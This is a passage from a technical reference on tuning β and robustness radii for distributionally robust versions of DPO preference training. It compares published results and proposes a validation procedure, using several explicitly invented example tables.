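| Wu and colleagues, dialogue, 40% flipped | Win rate | 49.0% | 61.7% |
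| Kim and colleagues, UltraFeedback, no flips | Win rate, reward model | 29.8% | 29.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, UltraFeedback, 30% flipped | Win rate, reward model | 28.2% | 29.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, health task, no flips | Win rate, GPT-4o-mini | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Kim and colleagues, health task, 30% flipped | Win rate, GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 54.8% |
| Jian and Yang, emotion, Qwen2.5-0.5B, combined shift | Accuracy | 82.6% | 81.3% |
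| Jian and Yang, emotion, Llama-3.2-1B, combined shift | Accuracy | 87.4% | 85.5% |

Outside its own paper, Dr. DPO did better than plain DPO when a minority of the labels were wrong, and usually worse when the labels were clean or the data shifted in some other way, though GPT-4o-mini slightly preferred Dr. DPO on the clean UltraFeedback labels. When 60% of the UltraFeedback labels were flipped, Dr. DPO was slightly worse than plain DPO, as expected of a method that relies on most labels being correct. The overall pattern fits Dr. DPO's design, which treats high-loss pairs as mislabelled.

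Kim and colleagues' version of Dr. DPO may also have been weaker than the original. Their UltraFeedback runs processed two pairs at a time and accumulated gradients over four steps. Unless the code stored the losses across steps, Dr. DPO could compare each pair with only one other.

WDPO's results are less consistent. In Jian and Yang's tests, it ranked well above plain DPO on the Qwen model but below it on the Llama model. rDPO, which corrects for a known flip rate, was less accurate than Dr. DPO in Wu and colleagues' comparison but did best under random flips in Jian and Yang's tests. When an attacker flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr. DPO was strong at low flip rates and TPO overtook it at higher ones. These rankings do not establish that any one method is best, because there were no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary.

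### Token-level and total-variation versions

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* builds on reinforced token optimization (RTO), which uses a DPO model to reward each token and trains the policy with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The robust version, DRTO, reweights spans of each response. It used radii of 0.01 for a KL ball and 0.1 for a chi-squared ball, the same for mathematics with Llama 3 8B as for programming with Qwen3-8B.

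DRTO scored up to 4.4 points above RTO on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and up to 2.7 points above it on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The supervised fine-tuned model, which had no preference training, scored 40.54% on LiveCodeBench. RTO lowered this to 37.84%, and the KL version of DRTO only brought it back to 40.54%, much as KLDPO may have only recovered a loss on the 8B model. A stronger KL term in RTO's reward might also have recovered the loss, but the programming comparison includes no such run. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the chi-squared version's lead of 0.61 points over RTO is a single problem.

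Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic proposed another variant in 2025. According to Xu and colleagues, it uses total-variation ambiguity sets for both DPO and reward-based training, and its theory covers how training converges on the robust loss. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. The exact worst case in such a set moves a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. With ρ = 0.1 and a batch of 128, that pair would have about 11% of the weight, and the effective sample size would be about 54.

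These weights depend only on the order of the losses, which β does not change when the h values are fixed. A total-variation radius would therefore not need to be rescaled with β, unlike KLDPO's temperature. This follows from the definition of the set, but it would need testing in a real run, where β also changes h.

### What a fair comparison needs

Plain DPO needs its own sweep of β, on the same data and with the same number of training steps as the robust method. The robust term might have a similar effect to raising β in KLDPO and lowering it in Dr. DPO, so the sweep should extend far enough in that direction to cover the equivalent values. If the best β is at the end of the range, the range is too short. The learning rate may also need retuning, particularly at very small values of β.

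Training every method for the same number of steps matters because plain DPO can peak early. A developer can save checkpoints at the same points in every run and apply one stopping rule to all methods. The robust methods can still take more computing time, since WDPO computes two gradients per step and DRTO took 16% to 17% longer than RTO. If computing time is the limit, plain DPO should get the time it saves as extra tuning runs.

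The comparison also has to be made at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Otherwise a robust method may win only because it ended up at a better distance from that model, which plain DPO could also reach with a different β. Since no single β will match both the steps and the divergence exactly, the practical solution is to fix the steps, run plain DPO at several values of β, and plot its quality against its KL divergence. Wu and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence in this way for film reviews.

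An invented example shows what the curve adds. All runs have the same number of steps.

| Run | KL from the reference model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, β = 0.03 | 14 | 52% |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | 8 | 55% |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.3 | 4 | 53% |
| Robust method, β = 0.1 | 5 | 56% |

A comparison at β = 0.3, a value a developer might have copied from elsewhere, would give the robust method a lead of 3 points. The lead over plain DPO at its best β is 1 point, which is what a developer gains by switching methods. At a KL divergence of 5, plain DPO would win about 53.5% of comparisons, by interpolation between its two nearest runs. The robust method's lead at equal divergence is therefore 2.5 points, which is evidence that the robust term does something other than move the model closer to its reference. If the robust run had landed on plain DPO's curve, changing β in plain DPO would have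 been enough to match it.

Both methods also need the same number of tuning runs. The best score from ten equally good runs is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, so a method with ten settings has an advantage over one with a single setting even if the settings have no effect. Picking each method's best setting on one set of prompts, then retraining with new random seeds and scoring the models on another set, corrects for this. The evaluation also has to be large, because a 2-point gap between win rates from independent judgments needs about 5,000 prompts per model to reach two standard errors. Having the judge compare the two models' answers directly usually requires fewer.

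None of the experiments described here varied β and the robust setting together in a full grid. A small grid for KLDPO would combine four values of β, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, with τ/β ratios of 1, 5 and infinity. The last ratio is plain DPO, so the grid includes the baseline's sweep and takes twelve runs per seed in total. If the best β is the same at all three ratios, a developer can tune β first and add the robust term afterwards. Otherwise, the developer has to tune the two together.

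## Choosing both settings without deployment data

Developers seldom have data from a model's future users when they tune β and a robust setting. If they had a few thousand prompts and preferences from those users, they could train every combination in a grid and keep the one that did best on them. Instead, they have to choose using data that resemble the training set and assume something about how later use will differ.

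### Sampling error and shift

Like the two penalties in double pessimism, a radius can cover both sampling error in the training pairs and distribution shift between those pairs and the deployment data. Only the sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows.

The best-developed rules for choosing a radius deal with sampling error. In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) consider all reweightings of n data points within a divergence of ρ/n. They prove that if ρ is a suitable quantile of the chi-squared distribution, the worst-case loss in this set is an upper confidence bound on the lowest loss achievable in the population. For a one-sided 95% bound, ρ is 2.71, which corresponds to a KL radius of 1.35/n.

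For 10,000 preference pairs, that radius is 0.000135. The weights at this radius reduce the effective sample size by about 2.7 pairs, and the reduction is the same for any large n, so the result is nearly the same as plain DPO. KLDPO has an implied radius of 0.5 when τ = 0.05, β = 0.01 and h has a spread of 10. Taken literally, the rule would give that radius to a dataset of about three pairs.

Changes in how a model is used can require radii of that larger size. If medical questions make up 3% of the training pairs and 30% of later use, the KL divergence between the two mixtures is 0.46, whether the developer has 1,000 training pairs or a million.

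In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) use a similar rule for Wasserstein sets. They choose the smallest radius at which, with 95% probability, the set contains a distribution whose best model parameters are also the best for the population that produced the sample. For one kind of penalized linear regression, the rule gives a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. With 100 input variables, their formula gives a penalty of 0.096 for 10,000 examples and 0.0096 for a million.

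This improves on older rules that bound the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. Those radii can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, so halving the radius in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy found that their rule performed about as well as cross-validation without the repeated training. But cross-validation also tests a model on data like its training data, so this result is not evidence that the radius covers a shift between training and deployment. The same limit applies to the bound in *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n at a given confidence level.

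Xu and colleagues developed WDPO for preferences that change after training, but the theorem behind its gradient penalty assumes a radius of order 1/√n. Under that assumption, the penalty approximates the worst-case loss with an error of order 1/n. A radius meant to cover a shift should stay the same as the dataset grows, so the theorem does not guarantee that the approximation is close for such a radius.

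Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, separates sampling error from the difference between the trial and target populations. In one of his examples, a state wants to decide who should join an employment programme, but the only trial took place in another state. He centres the ambiguity set on the trial state's whole population, not on the sample, and gives it a positive radius that stays fixed as more data reduce the error in estimating that population.

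A developer could do the same with a Wasserstein set for preference data, because the distance obeys the triangle inequality. The distance from the training sample to the deployment distribution is at most the distance from the sample to its population plus the distance from that population to the deployment distribution. The total radius can then be the sum of a part that shrinks with the sample size n and a fixed part for the shift to deployment. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two KL radii can't simply be added.

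The fixed part still needs a value. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, describe splitting the training set in two and using the distance between the parts as an initial radius. They point out that this fails with KL, because the divergence is infinite if one part contains an item missing from the other. This would almost always happen with a preference dataset, because the two halves would have different prompts.

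The distance between two random halves of the data measures only sampling error and tends to zero as the dataset grows. Splitting by source, country or year measures differences that remain with more data, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. This estimate depends on the distance between text embeddings and assumes that deployment is about as far from the training data as the groups are from one another.

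### Why ordinary validation picks weak settings

The standard way to choose a setting is to hold out some of the data and keep the setting with the best average performance on it. This biases the choice toward plain DPO, because held-out pairs from the same source show how much robustness lowers average performance but little of its benefit.

In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) use a robustness setting δ that corresponds to 1/τ, so δ = 0 means no robustness. In a logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer records, the average log-likelihood on new data was best at δ = 0.2, but only 1.1% better than at zero. In a portfolio problem with 50 months of returns on ten assets, every positive δ lowered the average, even with so little data. They also show that any improvement in the average disappears as the dataset grows.

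Using the robust loss to choose the settings is worse. For a fixed model, KLDPO's weighted loss always rises as τ falls. In the earlier example with four pairs, it was 0.505 at τ = 5 and 1.048 at τ = 0.5. A developer who keeps the run with the lowest robust loss will tend to keep the one with the least robustness. Dr. DPO has the opposite bias, because its lowest loss favours the setting that ignores the most data. On the same four pairs, its loss is 0.345 at β′ = 1 and 0.145 at β′ = 0.1, compared with a plain average of 0.451. Changing β also rescales the losses.

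Comparing settings requires a measure whose scale depends on neither the radius nor the KL strength, such as a judge's rating of generated answers or the share of held-out pairs that the model orders correctly. The comparison is still biased toward plain DPO unless some of the held-out data differ from the training data.

### Experience from image classification

Researchers in domain generalization have worked on this selection problem for longer. They train a model on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and test it on a domain it has not seen, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that a method is incomplete without a way of choosing its settings. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they trained 45,900 networks to compare plain training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets, using three ways of choosing the settings.

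Pooled validation holds out some examples from every training domain and picks the setting with the best accuracy on the combined held-out examples. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model without one domain, tests it on that domain, repeats this for each domain and averages the results. It assumes that the test domain is another draw from the process that produced the training domains. The third method evaluates settings on the test domain itself, which a real developer can't do, but limits each algorithm to 20 evaluations. The table shows the average accuracy on unseen domains.

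| How the settings were chosen | Plain training | Group DRO | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Test domain, 20 looks | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

Group DRO scored below plain training in every row, and no algorithm beat plain training by more than a point under any of the three selection methods. Using the test domain for selection added about 2 points, more than any choice of algorithm did.

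Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than pooled validation, even though it seems to simulate deployment more realistically. For plain training, most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the relation between image and label changes from one domain to another. Accuracy there was 52.0% with pooled validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. On the other six datasets, the gap averaged about 0.8 points.

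Pooled validation can also fail. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high accuracy on held-out data from the training domains often did badly on the test domain. The paper explains that the validation data contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so a model that uses them scores well. For example, if annotators in every source prefer longer answers, pooled validation will favour a β low enough for the model to exploit length.

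Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a better rule can be built from the training domains. He compared 64 combinations of ordinary training settings, such as learning rate and weight decay, on four image datasets. He used two of the datasets to design a rule that keeps the 16 combinations with the best pooled validation scores, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out average after subtracting the standard deviation across domains. He fixed the rule before running anything on the other two datasets.

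On those datasets, the rule beat pooled validation by 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It won on five test domains and lost on nine, with results ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. As Zaveri intended, all 14 of its choices had better robustness scores on the training domains than the choices of pooled validation, but this advantage usually did not carry over to the test domain.

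In an analysis made after seeing the results, Zaveri found that the rule won five times and lost three when it chose a combination of settings ranked second to eighth by pooled validation, and lost all six times when it chose one ranked lower. Accuracy also varied with the random seed. The standard deviation across seeds for one combination was typically 1.2 points on one dataset and 2.3 on the other, which is larger than most of the differences a developer tuning a robust DPO run would be trying to detect.

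These experiments concern image classifiers, and Zaveri did not tune a radius. An earlier stage of his study included product reviews, where a similar rule lowered accuracy by 0.34 points. The results are enough to justify choosing β by pooled validation and using held-out groups only as an extra test for the robust term.

Researchers have not settled on a better method. *PEER pressure* (2025) still tuned its settings on the test domain, following earlier work. It also reports creating a validation set by altering the training images, which assumes that the alterations resemble the real shift. Recent robust versions of DPO also leave the developer to choose the size of the shift. LatentCP-DPO calculates its label radius, but from pairs like those it trained on, so the radius does not account for a later change in preferences.

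### Substitutes for deployment data

**Fixed defaults.** The simplest option is to copy a value that worked elsewhere. Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 for Dr. DPO. On the larger Llama 2 13B model, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons and plain DPO won 59.1%. They acknowledge that other data and tasks may require a search for a suitable value.

The default also suits only a similar β, because the weights depend on β/β′. If h has a spread of 10, β′ = 1 gives an effective sample size of about 78% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.01. At the lower β, the weights are nearly equal, so the default is almost the same as plain DPO.

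Holding out annotator groups or data sources is the closest match to leave-one-domain-out validation and has the same weaknesses. Most preference datasets have only a few sources, and holding one out makes the training set smaller and changes its mixture. A good setting for the reduced mixture may be wrong for the full one. The groups also have to differ in the way that later users will. Holding out one of three groups of paid annotators from the same country may reveal little about users elsewhere.

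A developer can flip some of the training labels to simulate errors, train at several settings and test on clean labels. Because the best β′ depends on the flip rate, the developer mainly learns which setting suits the rate they chose. The true error rate is unknown, and the simulated flips add to errors already in the data. Real errors are probably less random too. For example, annotators may consistently prefer confident answers, and a model can learn that pattern without ever having a high loss on the pairs that contain it.

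**Several reward models.** Xu and colleagues simulated changing preferences with ArmoRM, which scores an answer on 19 qualities. In one experiment, they labelled the training pairs with an equal mixture of two qualities, such as honesty and complexity. They then scored the trained models at seven mixtures, from all of one quality to all of the other. These scores show how performance changes with the size of the shift, so a developer could pick the temperature τ that performs best at the two extremes. Xu and colleagues used these scores to compare methods and gave no rule for choosing τ.

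The approach assumes that people differ mainly in how much weight they put on the same qualities. All 19 scores come from one model, so they may share its mistakes. If every score rises with length, no mixture will penalize a model for writing too much. Reward models trained on separate data, or qualities the developer has not used for tuning, would provide a stronger test.

**Annotator disagreement as a label radius.** When several people judge each pair, the spread of their votes is a natural choice for the radius in DPO-PRO. This radius again accounts for sampling error, and it shrinks to zero as the number of votes increases.

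Disagreement between groups of annotators is more informative about shift, but the resulting radius can be too large to be useful. Suppose two equally large groups judge a pair, and 90% of one group and 50% of the other prefer the first response, so the pooled label is 0.7. To cover a future in which only the second group uses the model, the chi-squared radius must be (0.7 − 0.5)²/(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.19. At that radius, DPO-PRO stops learning from the pair, even though most of one group prefers the first response and the other group is evenly split.

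**Unlabelled deployment prompts.** A developer may have prompts from the new setting, perhaps from the logs of an earlier product, but no preferences. Kido studies the equivalent case, in which a government knows the characteristics of its own residents but not how they would respond to a programme. The government can then reweight the trial data to match those characteristics and needs a radius only for the change in responses.

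For DPO, the developer would estimate how much more or less common each kind of prompt is in the new setting and use that ratio as a fixed weight. In the medical example, each medical pair gets a weight of 10 and every other pair a weight of 0.72. The effective sample size is 29% of the dataset, a sign that the training data contain little information on medical questions. A label radius could then allow for changes in preferences.

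The weights cannot help with kinds of prompts that are missing from the training data, and Kido's assumptions rule out such prompts. Fixed weights can also lose their effect if the model fits every pair. Whether reweighting alone gives a robust answer depends on the ambiguity set. Kido finds that it does only in special cases, while work by Adjaho and Christensen from the same year, which uses a different Wasserstein set, implies that reweighting is enough.

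### Average performance against sensitivity to shift

Gotoh and colleagues suggest drawing new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, refitting the model at each value of δ, and plotting the mean of the resulting reward against its variance. The variance matters because a model with widely spread rewards can lose more reward if the bad cases become common.

In the logistic regression, δ = 0.2 reduced the variance by 33%, and δ = 0.4 reduced it by almost 40% with about the same mean as without robustness. In the portfolio problem, where the mean was highest without robustness, δ = 3 reduced the variance by 42% and the mean by 0.07%. Gotoh and colleagues prove that, for small δ and concave reward functions, the variance falls by nearly an order of magnitude more than the mean.

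They also examined two alternatives. Radii based on the usual confidence levels of 90%, 95% or 99% were far too cautious in the portfolio example. The satisficing approach sets a minimum acceptable worst-case reward and chooses the largest δ that still meets it. For the DPO loss, a suitable threshold would depend on β. For example, a well-fitted model can reach a worst-case loss below 0.6 at β = 0.1 but perhaps not at β = 0.01, where the losses stay close to 0.69 for much longer.

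The curve can show how large a shift must be before the robust model has the better worst-case average. For a small KL radius ρ, the worst-case average is approximately the mean minus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation. Suppose a reward model scores the answers of two trained models on the same prompts. Plain DPO has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and KLDPO has a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Their worst cases are equal when √(2ρ) = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so ρ = 0.02. A group growing from 20% to 28% of the prompts produces about this much divergence. A developer who expects larger shifts has a reason to choose KLDPO despite its lower mean.

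This calculation extends Gotoh and colleagues' idea to DPO and is untested. It uses rewards on generated answers, so β does not affect the scale. It covers only a different mix of the prompts already in the evaluation set, judged by the same reward model, so it misses new topics and changed preferences. Gotoh and colleagues' theory does not cover large values of δ or language models, whose training objective is not concave. Refitting a language model on dozens of resampled datasets would take too much compute, so a developer would have to estimate the variance from one or two runs per setting.

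### A procedure for tuning both settings

The procedure below follows from the formulas and results in this reference, but no experiment has tested it. It involves choosing β with plain DPO, setting the strength of the robust term by its effective sample size, and using plain DPO unless the robust term improves on it.

Setting a target effective sample size is better than setting τ directly because the target's meaning does not change with β. The table converts three targets into other units. The radius and temperature columns assume normally distributed losses. The last two columns show how much a group's share could grow if all the extra weight went to that group and was spread evenly within it.

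| Effective sample size | KL radius | τ, as a multiple of the losses' standard deviation | A group with 3% of the pairs could reach | A group with 20% could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 3.1 | 9% | 33% |
| 70% | 0.18 | 1.7 | 14% | 46% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 1.2 | 20% | 60% |

KLDPO weights individual pairs, so in practice it spreads the extra weight over high-loss pairs from every group. The last two columns are therefore upper limits on how much it can protect any one group. Even at 50%, it does not cover a rise in the share of medical questions from 3% to 30%. A developer who expects a shift of that size should collect medical data.

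Suppose the preference data come from five sources.

1. Hold out two whole sources, one for choosing settings and one for confirming the choice. From the other three, hold out a tenth of the prompts as ordinary data. Decide how much quality on ordinary data the robust term may cost, such as 1 point of win rate, and write the limit down before training.
2. Train plain DPO on the three remaining sources at β = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with the same number of steps. Choose the β with the best judged answers on ordinary prompts. If it is at the end of the range, extend the range. Log the standard deviation of the losses halfway through each run.
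3. Train plain DPO at four more values of β close to the best one, so that plain DPO gets as many tries as the robust method.
4. Train the robust method at the best β from step 2 and its two neighbours, with target effective sample sizes of 90%, 70% and 50%. Set the starting τ from the logged standard deviation at the same β, and raise it in any batch where the effective sample size falls below the target.
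5. Discard every setting, plain or robust, that loses more than the limit on ordinary prompts compared with the best plain run. Of the rest, keep the plain setting and the robust setting with the best results on the first held-out source.
6. Retrain both with three new seeds. Accept the robust setting only if it leads on both held-out sources and stays within the limit on ordinary prompts.
7. Train the chosen setting on all five sources.

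Steps 2 to 4 take 18 runs, step 6 takes six and step 7 takes one, for a total of 25. This assumes the developer has already chosen between KLDPO and Dr. DPO. Testing both adds nine robust runs, for a total of 34, and gives the robust methods twice as many tries as plain DPO.

An invented example shows how step 5 works. The best plain run is at β = 0.1. Each cell gives the change in win rate from that run, in points, first on the held-out source and then on ordinary prompts. The table omits the four extra plain runs because none does better.

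| β | Plain DPO | KLDPO, 90% | KLDPO, 70% | KLDPO, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.5 / −0.7 | +0.2 / −0.9 | +0.8 / −1.6 | +0.5 / −3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 / 0 | +0.4 / −0.1 | +1.5 / −0.6 | +1.9 / −1.8 |
| 0.3 | +0.6 / −0.5 | +0.9 / −0.8 | +0.7 / −1.4 | −0.4 / −2.6 |

The setting with the largest gain on the held-out source, 1.9 points, loses 1.8 points on ordinary prompts, which exceeds the limit. The best robust setting within the limit, β = 0.1 with an effective sample size of 70%, gains 1.5 points on the held-out source. Plain DPO gains 0.6 points there with a larger β of 0.3, so the robust term adds 0.9 points beyond what raising β alone would achieve.

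The limit on ordinary data also keeps the choice close to the settings that pooled validation favours, where Zaveri's rule had its only wins, but it doesn't protect against noise between seeds. If preference training varied as much between seeds as his image classifiers did, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of 1 to 1.9 points, too large to confirm the 0.9-point gain in the example. The repeated runs in step 6 give a rough estimate of the variation. If it is that large, the developer needs more seeds or should treat the gain as unproven and train plain DPO.
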